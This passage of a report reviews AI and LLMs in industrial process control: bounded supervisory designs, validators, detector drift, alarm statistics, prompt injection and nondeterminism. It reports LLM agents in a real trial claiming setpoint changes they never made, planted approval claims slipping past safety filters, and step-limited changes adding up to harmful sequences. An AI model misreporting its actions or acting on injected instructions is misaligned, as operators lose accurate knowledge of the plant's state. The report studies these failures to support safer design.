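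An owner can partly answer this objection by adding the detector without relying on it. Level C includes AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the accepted level of risk. The owner would still claim one failure in ten in the safety analysis and treat any improvement as a bonus. This works only if the detector does no harm elsewhere. If operators came to trust it and missed three alarms in ten themselves, and the detector caught half of those, the failure rate would be 15 per cent, worse than the original 10 per cent. The owner therefore needs some evidence even without relying on the detector, and the objection still stands for class III models.

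Engineers can also change the design so that less depends on the model. TR 5469 suggests separating the risks from the AI so that the AI moves to level C, and *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) describes adding a safety-monitoring function as a popular measure. Yokkaichi shows that a useful model can be accepted under such conditions, with independent interlocks and months of supervised trials. For functions that nobody can specify, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), on the standard for cars, recommended separate safety requirements instead of ruling out machine learning, but would have allowed it only in individual components.

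A small fixed model is much easier to assess than an LLM, as the exhaustive test of the two-input valve model showed. Supporters of the suppliers' line can object that equal treatment ignores this difference, which they see as the most important one between the two. But the classes already account for it, because every model has to meet the same standard and the small model can meet it with less work.

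The two approaches currently agree on most LLMs, and a ban by type is simpler to enforce. They differ over a deep network used to detect gas leaks in camera images, which is classical by type but may well be class III. They could also differ over LLMs as measurement improves. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) proposes measures for LLM agents, including how often an agent takes an unsafe action, whether it waits for confirmation and whether a person can interrupt it, and suggests using them as evidence in functional-safety analysis. The paper acknowledges that these measures are not a safety standard. A low rate of unsafe actions in tests would not show how the agent behaves in situations the tests omitted, and the same limit applies to tests of the pump network in January.

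## The case for letting a generative model act within checked limits

Under TR 5469, an LLM that can affect a safety function has no accepted route to approval, and the suppliers' table would let one act alone only on the least critical equipment. Some control researchers would give LLMs more authority. In their view, nobody has to certify the LLM itself if it can take only a few kinds of action, a conventional program checks each one, and the ordinary controllers and safety systems keep working underneath. The plant's guarantees then depend on parts that engineers already know how to assess.

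### Faults that automation leaves to the operator

Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, starts from the premise that engineers design conventional automation, including feedback loops and the optimising software that adjusts their setpoints, for conditions they have foreseen. When a fault takes the plant outside those conditions, the automation can only raise alarms and, as a last resort, trigger a trip. The operator has to choose any remedy short of a trip.

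*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a plant whose automatic controls can respond to a fault without identifying it. A reactor makes acetone and hydrogen, and a controller holds its pressure at 3.0 bar by venting the hydrogen. In one fault, the controller's pressure reading is 1.2 bar too low. The controller closes the vent to bring the reading back up to 3.0 bar, which sends the true pressure towards 4.2 bar. At 4.0 bar, an interlock that works from the true pressure stops the heating and opens the vent. The controller and interlock both work as designed, but neither identifies the faulty sensor. An operator might identify it by noticing that the reading dropped although the feed, temperature and vent had not changed.

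Shutting down whenever something looks wrong is a poor substitute. Alhazmi contrasts chemical plants with driverless metro trains, which can simply stop. Stopping a chemical plant loses production and takes the plant through shutdown and restart, when process accidents are concentrated.

LLMs are candidates for this job because operators do it by combining alarms, trends, conflicting readings, equipment diagrams and written procedures. Classical methods can detect a deviation and often locate the fault, but as Vyas and Mercangöz point out, a diagnosis alone is not enough to choose a remedy. The choice also depends on the state of the process, the standby equipment and the operating procedures. An LLM can take in all of this information as text and turn a plan into commands.

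The argument that the gap exists is stronger than the argument that an LLM is needed to fill it. Engineers can write rules for faults they expect, and in Alhazmi's own experiment on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated plant, a fixed table of rules kept the plant running as well as the LLM did. An LLM should be most useful for faults that nobody has written rules for, but Alhazmi acknowledges that ready-made components or procedures could address every situation in the experiment.

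### A slow supervisor over a fast controller

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey published in September, describe the arrangement in general terms. A fast controller κ computes the command u from the state of the plant, x, and a set of parameters, θ, such as setpoints or limits:

u(t) = κ(x(t); θ(tₖ))

The LLM changes θ only at the times tₖ, which are seconds or minutes apart, and the controller uses the last value in between. The LLM's choice is θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal choice and δ is the error, including any hallucination. If a change in θ never changes the command by more than L times as much, an error δ shifts the command by at most L‖δ‖. If the controlled plant is also input-to-state stable, meaning that bounded disturbances cause only bounded deviations, bounded LLM errors cause only bounded deviations too.

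A generative model's slow answers and failed calls fit the same framework. A slow answer acts like a network delay, and a failed call acts like a lost message, after which the controller keeps the old value. Control engineers have well-developed methods for both.

The weak step is the bound on δ, which Du and Chan acknowledge nobody can yet supply in general. An LLM can be confident when it is wrong, so its error rate cannot be inferred from its output probabilities. Du and Chan call their result "a design template, not a theorem" and found almost no stability proofs for systems with an LLM in the loop.

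Fixed limits on the LLM's actions crudely bound its errors. If a temperature setpoint has to stay between 52 and 67°C, for example, it can't be wrong by more than 15 degrees. Engineers don't need to understand the LLM to study whether the plant can tolerate an error that large. They do need to study the plant, because, as Vyas and Mercangöz warn, a setpoint inside its permitted range does not guarantee that the process stays within safe limits. For the same reason, TR 5469 would still place such an LLM at level C.

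### Five degrees of authority

Du and Chan distinguish four ways of connecting an LLM to a control loop and find that the guarantees weaken as the connection tightens. The possibilities fall into five levels when ranked by what a plant owner would have to permit.

In its most limited role, the LLM explains data to an operator, for instance by attributing a dozen alarms to one failed pump. Du and Chan consider this kind of role the easiest to certify because it is farthest from the fast control loop. All the guarantees about the controllers and the safety system still hold, but nothing guarantees that the explanation is true.

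Next, the LLM may recommend an action. The command still comes from a person, so the control guarantees still hold, but whether the action suits the situation now depends on how well somebody checks it. Checking is easiest when the recommendation is a number that engineers can test before use. In a February 2026 review, *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues asked an LLM to tune a controller for a simple process. They wanted a rise time of less than one second and an overshoot, the amount by which the output passes its target, of less than 20 per cent. The LLM returned three gains, which set how strongly the controller reacts to an error. In simulation, the overshoot was about 20 per cent, at the limit.

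An engineer can calculate whether a PID loop is stable from its three gains and a model of the process, wherever the gains came from. Similarly, engineers can verify PLC code written by an LLM before loading it. Nosrati and colleagues nevertheless call LLMs "unreliable for practical control design", because the models make reasoning errors and have difficulty balancing performance against robustness.

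At the third degree, the LLM chooses among approved procedures and starts one itself. Alhazmi's design offers four that engineers have audited: production cuts of 25 and 50 per cent, made in stages, a step that lowers the pressure, and a move to the lowest stable production rate. The engineers' checks on each procedure remain valid, but nobody can guarantee that the LLM will pick the right one at the right time. In the simulated acetone plant, for example, a production cut that helps when the reactor's outlet is blocked could overheat the reactor when its heater is stuck at full output, because there is less incoming feed to absorb the heat. Repeatedly switching between operating modes can also destabilise a plant even if each mode is stable, and according to Du and Chan, researchers have hardly analysed switches that an LLM triggers.

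The fourth degree lets the LLM change setpoints or controller parameters within bounds, which Du and Chan regard as the best compromise at present. The inner loop stays stable if it is stable for every value the LLM may choose. This condition is easier to meet for setpoints than for gains. In a linear loop, moving the setpoint does not affect stability, whereas too high a gain can cause growing oscillations. ControlAgent, a system in which LLM agents adjust gains and a program evaluates each attempt, succeeded almost every time on its test problems. But Nosrati and colleagues note that it handles only linear systems whose behaviour does not change over time, and a real reactor is nonlinear and does change. Even if the loop is stable, the LLM may choose a bad setpoint.

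At the highest degree, the LLM commands valves and motors directly, replacing the conventional loop that had been proved stable. The only remaining protections are the independent safety system and any filter that engineers put between the LLM and the equipment. One kind of filter uses a control barrier function, a formula whose value is at least zero while the plant is in a safe region. The filter changes each command as little as necessary to keep the plant in that region, but it needs a good model of the plant. LLMs are also too slow for most fast loops. Du and Chan mention experiments in which GPT-4o controlled the climate of a greenhouse, which changes slowly enough for an LLM. Alhazmi rules out direct control by giving the LLM no way to specify a valve position. Du and Chan think LLMs are restricted to slower roles because of what engineers can currently prove, and they do not see the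 restriction as permanent. Some experimental robots already have such models in the fast loop.

### A request for eight degrees

Designs that let an LLM act usually follow a pattern called propose, validate, execute. In the following invented example, the checks are of the kind Alhazmi describes. A reactor is running at 60°C and its output is falling. The LLM attributes this to an ageing catalyst and proposes raising the temperature setpoint by 8 degrees. The validator, a conventional program, permits steps of at most 3 degrees.

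| Check | Proposal: 60 to 68°C | Revision: 60 to 63°C |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a setpoint the LLM may change? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the new value between 50 and 70°C? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the step at most 3 degrees? | No, it is 8 | Yes |
| Have 30 minutes passed since the last change? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the simulated plant avoid a trip? | Not run | Yes |
| Result | Rejected | Accepted |

When the validator rejects the proposal, it returns the name of the failed check, the requested step and the permitted one. The LLM uses this information to propose 63°C instead. Alhazmi's design allows one such revision. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a version in which several LLM agents share the work. The system sends a faulty plan back to the agent that made it and a faulty setting back to the agent that chose it.

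For the last check in Alhazmi's design, the validator simulates the next six hours with and without the change. It rejects a change that would cause a trip, make one happen sooner or reduce a safety margin too much. In Vyas and Mercangöz's plant, the ordinary controller then uses the accepted setpoint to work out the valve position, but an active interlock can override that position, and a damaged valve may still fail to move.

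The step limit only slows the LLM. With a change every 30 minutes, it could still reach 68°C an hour after the first step, in steps of 3, 3 and 2 degrees. The delay gives the operator time to see whether the output recovers. But the validator did not check the diagnosis, so if the catalyst is not the problem, three permitted steps lead to the same wrong temperature. Alhazmi concedes that checks on single actions can miss a harmful sequence. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, also limit the total change, which could have stopped the LLM at 63 or 66°C in this example.

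### Response times and evidence from real equipment

Supporters of this approach accept that LLMs respond slowly and that their response times vary. The simulations provide little evidence on whether LLMs respond fast enough, because Vyas and Mercangöz stop the simulated clock while the LLM decides, and Alhazmi applies each accepted action after a fixed three minutes, however long the LLM took. In a real plant, the fault keeps developing while the LLM decides. If the pressure is ten minutes away from its trip limit and each answer takes three minutes, one rejected proposal and its revision leave only four minutes for the remedy to work.

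The LLM cannot correct some faults with the actions it is allowed to take, however fast it responds. In four of Vyas and Mercangöz's 20 fault scenarios, all four involving a loss of condenser cooling, no single action they evaluated could have led to a recovery.

Most of the evidence comes from simulation, as Du and Chan also observe. Alhazmi tested a single simulated process and did not compare the results with human operators, and does not claim a safety integrity level (SIL). According to Alhazmi, no published study has measured how much performance this kind of control loses when it moves from a simulation to a real plant.

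In a rare test on real equipment, Joo and Kim had LLM agents control a plant that dries air for industrial dry rooms using commercial machines and a PLC. The agents could change one setpoint per run, and only through a safety layer, a fixed program that checked the setpoint, its new value, the step size, the total change, the waiting time and whether a person had recently intervened. The agents were given a goal but not the limits or the permitted setpoint, so they had to learn both from refusals. They brought the humidity or temperature into its target band in 12 of 14 runs. The safety layer refused 25 of their 61 commands: 15 were for a setpoint that was off limits, 9 exceeded the limit on total change, and 1 exceeded the limit on step size.

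The agents' own reports were less reliable than their control. In at least four runs, they reported setpoint changes they had not made. In one of these, an agent issued no command for more than three hours while reporting five changes, four of them with values it claimed to have read back from the plant. An operator who relied on those reports would have been misled about the state of the plant. The safety layer's own record of every command made it possible to expose the error.

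These runs are stronger evidence for allowing bounded setpoint changes than any simulation could be, but they do not test the argument from abnormal situations. The agents had routine tasks on a working plant, such as making the air slightly warmer or more humid. Joo and Kim tested fault diagnosis separately, on replayed records, where the agents could not act. None of these studies let an LLM diagnose a real fault and then correct it on running equipment.

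## How each kind of model goes wrong

Some of the LLM agents in Joo and Kim's trial reported setpoint changes that they had never made. The learned controller at Yokkaichi could not have made this mistake, because it outputs only valve settings, but it could have set a valve badly for days while every number on the screen looked normal. The two kinds of model fail for partly different reasons, and a check that catches one failure can miss the other.

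### Drift after a change in the plant

A classical model is accurate only while the plant resembles the one that produced its training data. When the two diverge, the model loses accuracy, which engineers call "drift". CISA lists changes to the production process as one cause. Suppose the steam-heated vessel switches to a thicker liquid, which heats more slowly. The model that estimates scale in the steam jacket was trained on data in which slow heating always meant a dirty jacket, so its estimate is now 4 mm of scale for a clean one. The figure looks plausible, so a technician may not discover the error until they open the jacket.

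Drift in an anomaly detector is more conspicuous. Many such detectors predict what the sensors should read in normal operation and raise an alarm when the prediction errors, called residuals, become unusual. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, measured how unusual the residuals were at each moment by

e = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ),

where r is the list of residuals, and μ and Σ are their mean and covariance during normal training. An error in a reading that is usually easy to predict therefore counts for more than the same error in a noisy one. They set a threshold that 1 per cent of normal training readings exceeded and applied it to later records from SWaT, a water-treatment test bed. For four of five detectors, 78 to 80 per cent of the later normal readings exceeded it. For the fifth, 1.3 per cent did. These figures come from the researchers' own measure and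 not from the detectors' alarm rules, and they do not show what had changed in the test bed.

Recalculating μ and Σ from recent data can improve a detector or make it worse. Shi and colleagues tried it on 15 combinations of detector and data set, after using a screening test to predict which ones needed it. All eight combinations that the test classed as not needing updates got worse, and four of the other seven improved. They measured performance as the probability that a reading taken during an attack scores higher than a normal one. This averaged 0.751 with no updates, 0.759 when all combinations were updated and 0.809 when only those selected by the test were updated. The screening test used each complete recording, so a plant could not have applied it in this form while running.

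Owners also have to decide what to do during the update. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends a separate monitor that notices a change of operating regime, suspends the detector and starts retraining. This stops the false alarms but leaves the plant without the detector just after something has changed. Drift monitors can also raise false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested five of them on income data and found that one common type often raised false alarms when it compared batches of fewer than about 200 samples.

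### Conditions and faults that the data lacked

A plant can also run normally in conditions that are absent from a model's training data. The simulated Tennessee Eastman plant has several operating modes, and *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that a detector trained in one mode may not work in another. The model still returns an answer in unfamiliar conditions. For example, if engineers fitted the scale estimate on data from steam flows of 2 to 4 tonnes an hour, a simple weighted sum might return −3 mm during start-up at 0.5 tonnes an hour. That is clearly an error because thickness can't be negative, but a neural network might return a believable 2 mm. A program that checks each input against its training range would catch both cases, but it would miss an unfamiliar combination of values that are each within range.

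Serious faults are often missing from the data because plants work hard to avoid them. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) divided the records of a real sodium test loop with 143 data channels into 2,796 segments. Of these, 96.4 per cent showed steady operation, and none showed a start-up, shutdown or period of trouble.

Simulated faults can only partly fill the gap. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) describes data from the Tennessee Eastman simulator, which detector developers have used heavily, as "considerably better behaved than real process data". Blakely constructed the same kinds of disturbance for this simulator and for recorded data from the sodium loop, and ran 11 detectors on both with a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1 per cent. When a sensor drifted and dropped out at moderate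 severity, the best neural detector flagged all the affected readings on the simulator but only about 10 per cent on the real loop. The best of the simpler statistical detectors flagged all of them on both. But even the statistical detectors' detection rate fell from 100 to 6 per cent when the disturbance was an artificial oscillation in flow.

A chemical plant and a sodium loop differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show that simulation caused the drop. Steady operation also suits simple methods, and Blakely expects the neural detectors to do better in a plant that often starts, stops or changes product. Even so, the comparison shows that an owner should not rely on a detection rate from a simulator to predict the rate in the plant.

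### Faulty sensors and badly set objectives

A model receives information about the process only through its inputs, so a wrong reading can produce a wrong output even when the model works perfectly. Detectors that measure different quantities can catch sensor faults that others miss. One of Blakely's detectors scores how fast the readings change. It did no better than chance when several related sensors shifted by a constant amount, because the differences between consecutive readings stayed the same. It did worse than chance on sensors stuck at one abnormal value, because a stuck sensor's readings change less than a healthy one's. A detector that compares the levels of the readings perfectly separated the stuck sensors from normal operation.

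Learned control policies can fail even with good sensors and representative data. Training finds a policy that scores well on the engineers' reward formula, even if the formula doesn't capture what they wanted. Suppose the vessel's controller loses (T − T*)² points for missing the target temperature T*, plus c points for each unit of steam, and each extra degree takes k more units of steam. The penalty is smallest at T = T* − ck/2, so if ck is 4, the trained policy will hold the liquid 2 degrees too cold for as long as it runs. If the engineers instead penalised pressure alarms, the policy might learn to run just under the alarm limit, where it avoids the penalty but leaves almost no safety margin.

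Such a policy passes any test based on its own reward, so engineers have to judge it by another measure, such as product quality or distance from the trip limit. Operators may also find the fault hard to recognise. The valve movements at Yokkaichi puzzled the operators there even though that policy worked well, and a policy that exploited a bad reward could look just as strange, or quite ordinary.

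### How many alarms are true

A low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms when real faults are rare. Take a detector that checks a pump once a minute and wrongly raises an alarm in 1 per cent of normal checks. It makes 43,200 checks in 30 days and raises about 432 false alarms, or 14 a day. If one real fault occurs in that time and the detector catches it with one alarm, the share of true alarms is

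1 / (1 + 432) ≈ 0.2 per cent.

If the fault lasts an hour and sets off an alarm every minute, 60 of 492 alarms (12 per cent) are true, and the operator still has to deal with 432 false ones. If the fault sets off only one alarm, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.002 per cent for half of the alarms to be true.

Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right in 43,199 of the 43,200 checks and would miss the only fault. Blakely therefore sets the false-alarm rate first and then compares how much each detector finds. With a check every 30 seconds, a rate of 0.1 per cent means about three false alarms a day, and 1 per cent means about 29.

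Engineers can require several alarms in a row before a detector alerts anyone. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur with a probability of 0.01³, or about once in two years if the detector checked every minute. But they are rarely independent, because whatever caused the first is usually still there a minute later. A detector that had drifted as far as the four on SWaT would routinely flag three normal readings in a row. The same arithmetic would apply to an LLM monitoring the pump. CISA warns that alarm errors can distract operators and cause needless shutdowns.

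### Connections and evidence that do not exist

A generative model can be wrong about things that a classical model cannot express. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant that the equipment maker GE Vernova installed at two gas power plants. After a trip, the assistant helps engineers trace which signals could have caused it. The assistant needs an exact map of the control logic to do this, and the developers first tried to get one by giving a 6,979-page printout to a vision-language model, an LLM that also accepts images.

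The output for individual pages looked plausible, but over the whole document only 51 per cent of the connections listed by Qwen 3.5, a large open model, matched the real controller. The comparison did not even require the exact pin to match. Qwen copied 36 per cent of the equations exactly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested on 100 pages, got 24 per cent of connections and 4 per cent of equations right. About two-thirds of the pages contained no diagram, and the output for these pages included components that did not exist.

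Some equations were missing a "not". One trip signal in the plant depends on the rule "(A or D) and not B and C". If the "not" is missing, an engineer investigating a trip will look for evidence that B was on, when B would have prevented the trip. An LLM would explain the wrong rule as fluently as the right one.

The developers found the errors by comparing the map with a file exported from the engineering software. A conventional program can read that file in under ten seconds. They now use the file and rely on the LLM only to interpret questions and explain the results of a fixed search. An earlier version let an LLM agent decide what to look up, and the agent sometimes answered without looking anything up. Fu and Gabriel caution that the final version's explanations may still contain errors, although the engineer can see the retrieved evidence beside them.

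These failures all occur because an LLM is likely to continue a page of control logic with more control logic, whether or not the plant contains it. A second LLM is not a dependable check because it works the same way. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant, having an LLM review the proposed actions made the outcome worse in some configurations.

### Arithmetic and units

LLMs also make numerical errors. In *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), researchers used GPT and Claude models to set up a simulation of a chemical deposition process. One model set the gas velocity at the inlet to 14.6 metres per second, but the correct value, calculated from the flow, pressure, temperature and tube size, was 3.45. Nobody noticed the error for thirteen prompts. Another model took the molar mass of carbon as 12 kilograms per mole instead of 0.012, which made a later result wrong by a factor of about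 1,000.

How often this happens is less clear. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) found that pure computation errors were rare in engineering design tasks, at 9 per cent or less, and *EngTrace* (2025) found almost no unit errors in engineering problems. But *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026) lists arithmetic-related failures among the most frequent errors of vision-language models in three engineering subjects.

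The studies define calculation errors differently, which probably explains part of their disagreement. *EngTrace* counts a calculation error only if every earlier step is right. The study of vision-language models includes unit mismatches and wrongly defined parameters, and it found that arithmetic errors tended to accompany a wrong equation. Arithmetic alone is probably not the main weakness of a strong LLM. A conventional program can instantly recompute a velocity, but someone has to request the check and the equation has to be right.

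### The same command in two machine states

An LLM may also lack the one fact that decides the answer. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) tested this with what they call an answerability audit in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*. A typical command is "set machine speed to 100 RPM", on a machine with a light curtain, a beam that detects a person reaching in. The correct answer is to allow the command if the beam is clear and deny it if something interrupts the beam, but the command is identical in both cases.

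The audit contains 15 such pairs from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. In 12 pairs, the two states differ in a single value. Four open models answered "allow" or "deny", first from the command alone, then with the machine's rules added, and finally with its current state as well. The researchers ran each case five times and scored the most frequent answer. A pair counted as correct only if both answers were correct.

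| Model (billions of parameters) | Command only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14) | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Mistral Small (24) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Conventional rule program | not run | not run | 15 of 15 |

In the first two columns, the model doesn't see the state, so its input is the same for both halves of a pair. It therefore allows the command with the same probability, q, in both halves, and on average gets q + (1 − q) = 1 of the two answers right, whatever q is. Taukoor and colleagues attribute the three successes in those columns to random variation between runs.

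Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading here. Of the 50 test cases, 33 were unsafe. When given only the text, the larger Mistral model scored 66 per cent by denying every command, and the smaller one scored 34 per cent by allowing every command, so the gap between their scores did not reflect any ability to distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

Three of the models improved when the state was included in the prompt, but Llama still denied almost everything. The researchers then swapped the two states within each pair, which also swapped the correct answers. Mistral Small got both new answers right in 14 pairs, Qwen in 11, the small Mistral in 4 and Llama in 1. The models that had improved were therefore responding to the state values, not just to a longer prompt.

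The test is small, and the researchers wrote most of it themselves. Only the filling station's rules came from a real PLC program. The rule program scored 15 because it applied the same rules that defined the correct answers. Its score shows that the information was sufficient, but not that the program would keep a real machine safe. The state values were complete, current and clearly labelled, which plant data often are not. Nobody executed the commands, and the models could not defer a decision. The four models are also small, so their scores when given the state values are weak evidence of how the best current models would perform.

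The proof has no such limits. It holds for LLMs of any size and for classical models. A neural network that set the machine's speed without input from the light curtain could not tell the two states apart either. But a classical model has a fixed list of inputs, so an engineer can see before installation that the light curtain is missing from it. An LLM's input changes with every request, and the LLM can give a confident verdict even when the input lacks the value needed to decide.

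The wording of a prompt is another source of error in generative models. In a separate test, Taukoor and colleagues gave the models 87 commands that explicitly asked to bypass a protection. The small Mistral model denied 64 of them when given only the command and 69 when the prompt also included the machine's rules. Its verdict switched on 21 commands, 13 to "deny" and 8 to "allow", though some of these switches may be due to chance. Wording cannot affect a classical model with fixed numerical inputs.

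### Frontier models on plant tasks

Stronger models have been tested more on maintenance than on control. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests how well models recommend maintenance actions from rules about equipment. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.6 per cent, GPT-5.4 73.3 per cent and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro 72.7 per cent. The best score had risen only 8.2 points since OpenAI's o1, compared with 19.4 points on a well-known test of general science questions. This suggests that progress on science questions carries over only partly to industrial plants.

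*PHMForge* (2026) sets 99 tasks in equipment health, such as diagnosing faults and estimating how long a part will last. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8 per cent at the first attempt and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64.6 per cent. *PHMForge* mentions that studies of industrial adoption typically require about 85 per cent for unsupervised operation. A model at that level would still fail about 15 per cent of the tasks, more than the 10 per cent failure rate that HSE assumes for an operator responding to an alarm, although the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

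Two older models, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, each completed about 65 per cent of a set of maintenance scenarios described in *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026). They failed mostly at counting across documents, combining sources and following connections between pieces of equipment that no document stated outright.

Both benchmarks that tested 2026 models date from the spring, and newer models may do better. A model that scored higher would still need the plant's state as input. Given that state, a frontier model might well solve all 15 of the audit's pairs, but this is untested.

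### Manipulated readings and planted instructions

Attackers can cause models to fail. In *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems*, a review of 101 studies, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of attack on a model. Poisoning corrupts the training data, evasion subtly alters the inputs to a model in use, and extraction uses repeated queries to copy what the model has learned. They warn that an attack on a model in a control system can damage equipment as well as data.

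An attacker evades a classical model by feeding it false numbers. In one of Blakely's disturbances, earlier readings replaced the live ones. At the 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate and moderate severity, even the best detectors flagged none of the replayed readings on either the simulator or the sodium loop. This is not surprising, because the sensors had recorded every value while the plant was running normally. A better detector of the same type would face the same difficulty. An independent instrument that the attacker has not reached could show that the live process differs from the replayed readings. Blakely did not test attackers who adapt to the detector, and they would be harder to catch.

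Retraining a detector on recent data is the usual remedy for drift, but doing so automatically gives an attacker a way to poison the model. If an attack is under way when the data are collected, the detector can learn to treat it as normal. Shi and colleagues paused the updates whenever alarms were frequent, but some detectors still lost their ability to distinguish attacks from normal operation.

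LLMs are exposed to false readings and poisoned training data too, and also to prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in the model's input for it to follow. CISA lists prompt injection among the security risks specific to AI. An LLM receives the operator's question, the alarm log, the manual and the maintenance tickets as one sequence of tokens, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from information. Someone who can write a ticket may therefore be able to influence the LLM's advice without touching a sensor or the control network. The harm depends on what the LLM is allowed to do and on the limits that other programs enforce.

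Filters that inspect the text give limited protection, because they can recognise a claim of approval but can't tell from the text whether it is true. The answerability study illustrates this with ten commands that included a claim that somebody had approved them. A model that translated commands into controller changes proposed an action for all ten, even though the researchers had told it to refuse unsafe requests. Llama Guard 3, a model built to flag harmful text, missed nine of the ten, and a similar filter, Granite Guardian 3, missed three. The sample is tiny, and the commands were direct rather than planted.

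### Differences of kind and of degree

| | Classical model | Generative model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cause | The plant or a sensor no longer matches the training data, or the objective is badly set | Likely text does not match this plant | Degree |
| Possible wrong output | A number, class, alarm or setpoint | Also invented connections, procedures or reports of actions | Kind |
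| Deciding fact absent from the input | Can't tell the two cases apart; the gap is visible in the input list | Can't tell the two cases apart; the gap may differ with each request | Degree |
| Appearance to the operator | A plausible number, a slow bias or a flood of alarms | Fluent text, whether right or wrong | Degree |
| What detects the error | Later measurements, range checks, independent sensors | Comparison of each claim with its source and with live plant data | Degree |
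| Manipulation through data | False readings, poisoned training data | The same | Degree |
| Manipulation through instructions | Not possible with numerical inputs | Prompt injection | Kind |

Both differences of kind arise because an LLM can write and read open-ended text. Engineers can reduce the difference that comes from output by limiting what the LLM may return. If a program accepts only the names of four approved procedures, it rejects any procedure the LLM invents. The LLM can still choose the wrong one of the four, but so could a classical classifier. The difference that comes from input is harder to remove, because an LLM that may not read logs, manuals and tickets loses most of its advantage over a classical model.

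Errors are much easier to detect in the classical model's estimates of scale thickness than in an LLM's replies. Technicians measure the scale at every cleaning, so the vessel's owner can calculate the model's typical error in millimetres and watch whether it grows. A single LLM reply may contain a reading, a diagnosis, a reference to the manual and a recommendation, each of which can be wrong separately and needs its own check.

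In a plant that uses both kinds of model, an LLM's errors can also hide a classical model's false alarms. If an owner asks an LLM to explain every alarm from the pump detector, the LLM may produce 432 plausible causes in a month for faults that never occurred.

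## Whether the same input must always give the same output

Suppliers distinguish the two kinds of model by whether they are deterministic, but *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* uses the term in more than one sense. One footnote describes a non-deterministic AI as one whose action can differ between cycles "with the same or similar inputs", which combines two separate conditions: varying when the input is the same and varying when it is only similar. Elsewhere, the briefing casts doubt on whether engineers can "deterministically" assure large conventional programs, because an input can take too many paths through the code. Such a program normally gives the same output each time it receives the same input, but engineers do not know what it will do with inputs they have not tried.

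The word covers at least four properties, and a model can have one without the others:

| Property | For a model that sets the vessel's steam valve | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same readings always give the same valve position | The position is wrong every time |
| Predictability on untried inputs | Engineers know roughly what the model will do at readings they never tested | The answer comes too late |
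| Bounded response time | The answer always arrives before a deadline | The answer is wrong or random |
| Stability across versions | An update leaves the answers unchanged | Old errors survive the update |

### How temperature changes the answer

Temperature determines how the software turns an LLM's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. If token i has the score sᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

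pᵢ = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/T).

Suppose an LLM that controls the steam valve can answer only "open", "hold" or "close", and gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the answer with the highest score, "open".

| Temperature | "open" | "hold" | "close" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | almost 0 |
| 0 | always | never | never |

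At a temperature of 0.2, an LLM run once a minute with these scores would still output "hold" about ten times a day. Longer replies vary more. If the most likely token at each step had a probability of 99.3 per cent, only about half of 100-token replies would contain the most likely token at every step.

An engineer can remove this variation by choosing temperature 0 or fixing the seed, the number that determines the software's random draws. Some suppliers don't offer the choice. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) repeated its tests on ten models, nine of which had no temperature control.

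### Why replies still vary at temperature 0

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test in which the company's researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

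The cause begins with rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it rounds the result back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238 and rounds to 1,240. Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most LLMs, keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects their results.

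That order can change with the number of users. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the GPU divides up its sums differently depending on the batch size, so the scores for one user's question depend slightly on how busy the server is. A tiny shift in the scores changes the chosen token only if the top two tokens are almost tied, but one changed token can alter the rest of the reply, because the LLM chooses each token based on the ones before it. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then in batches. The two versions of a reply usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but diverged quickly after the first difference.

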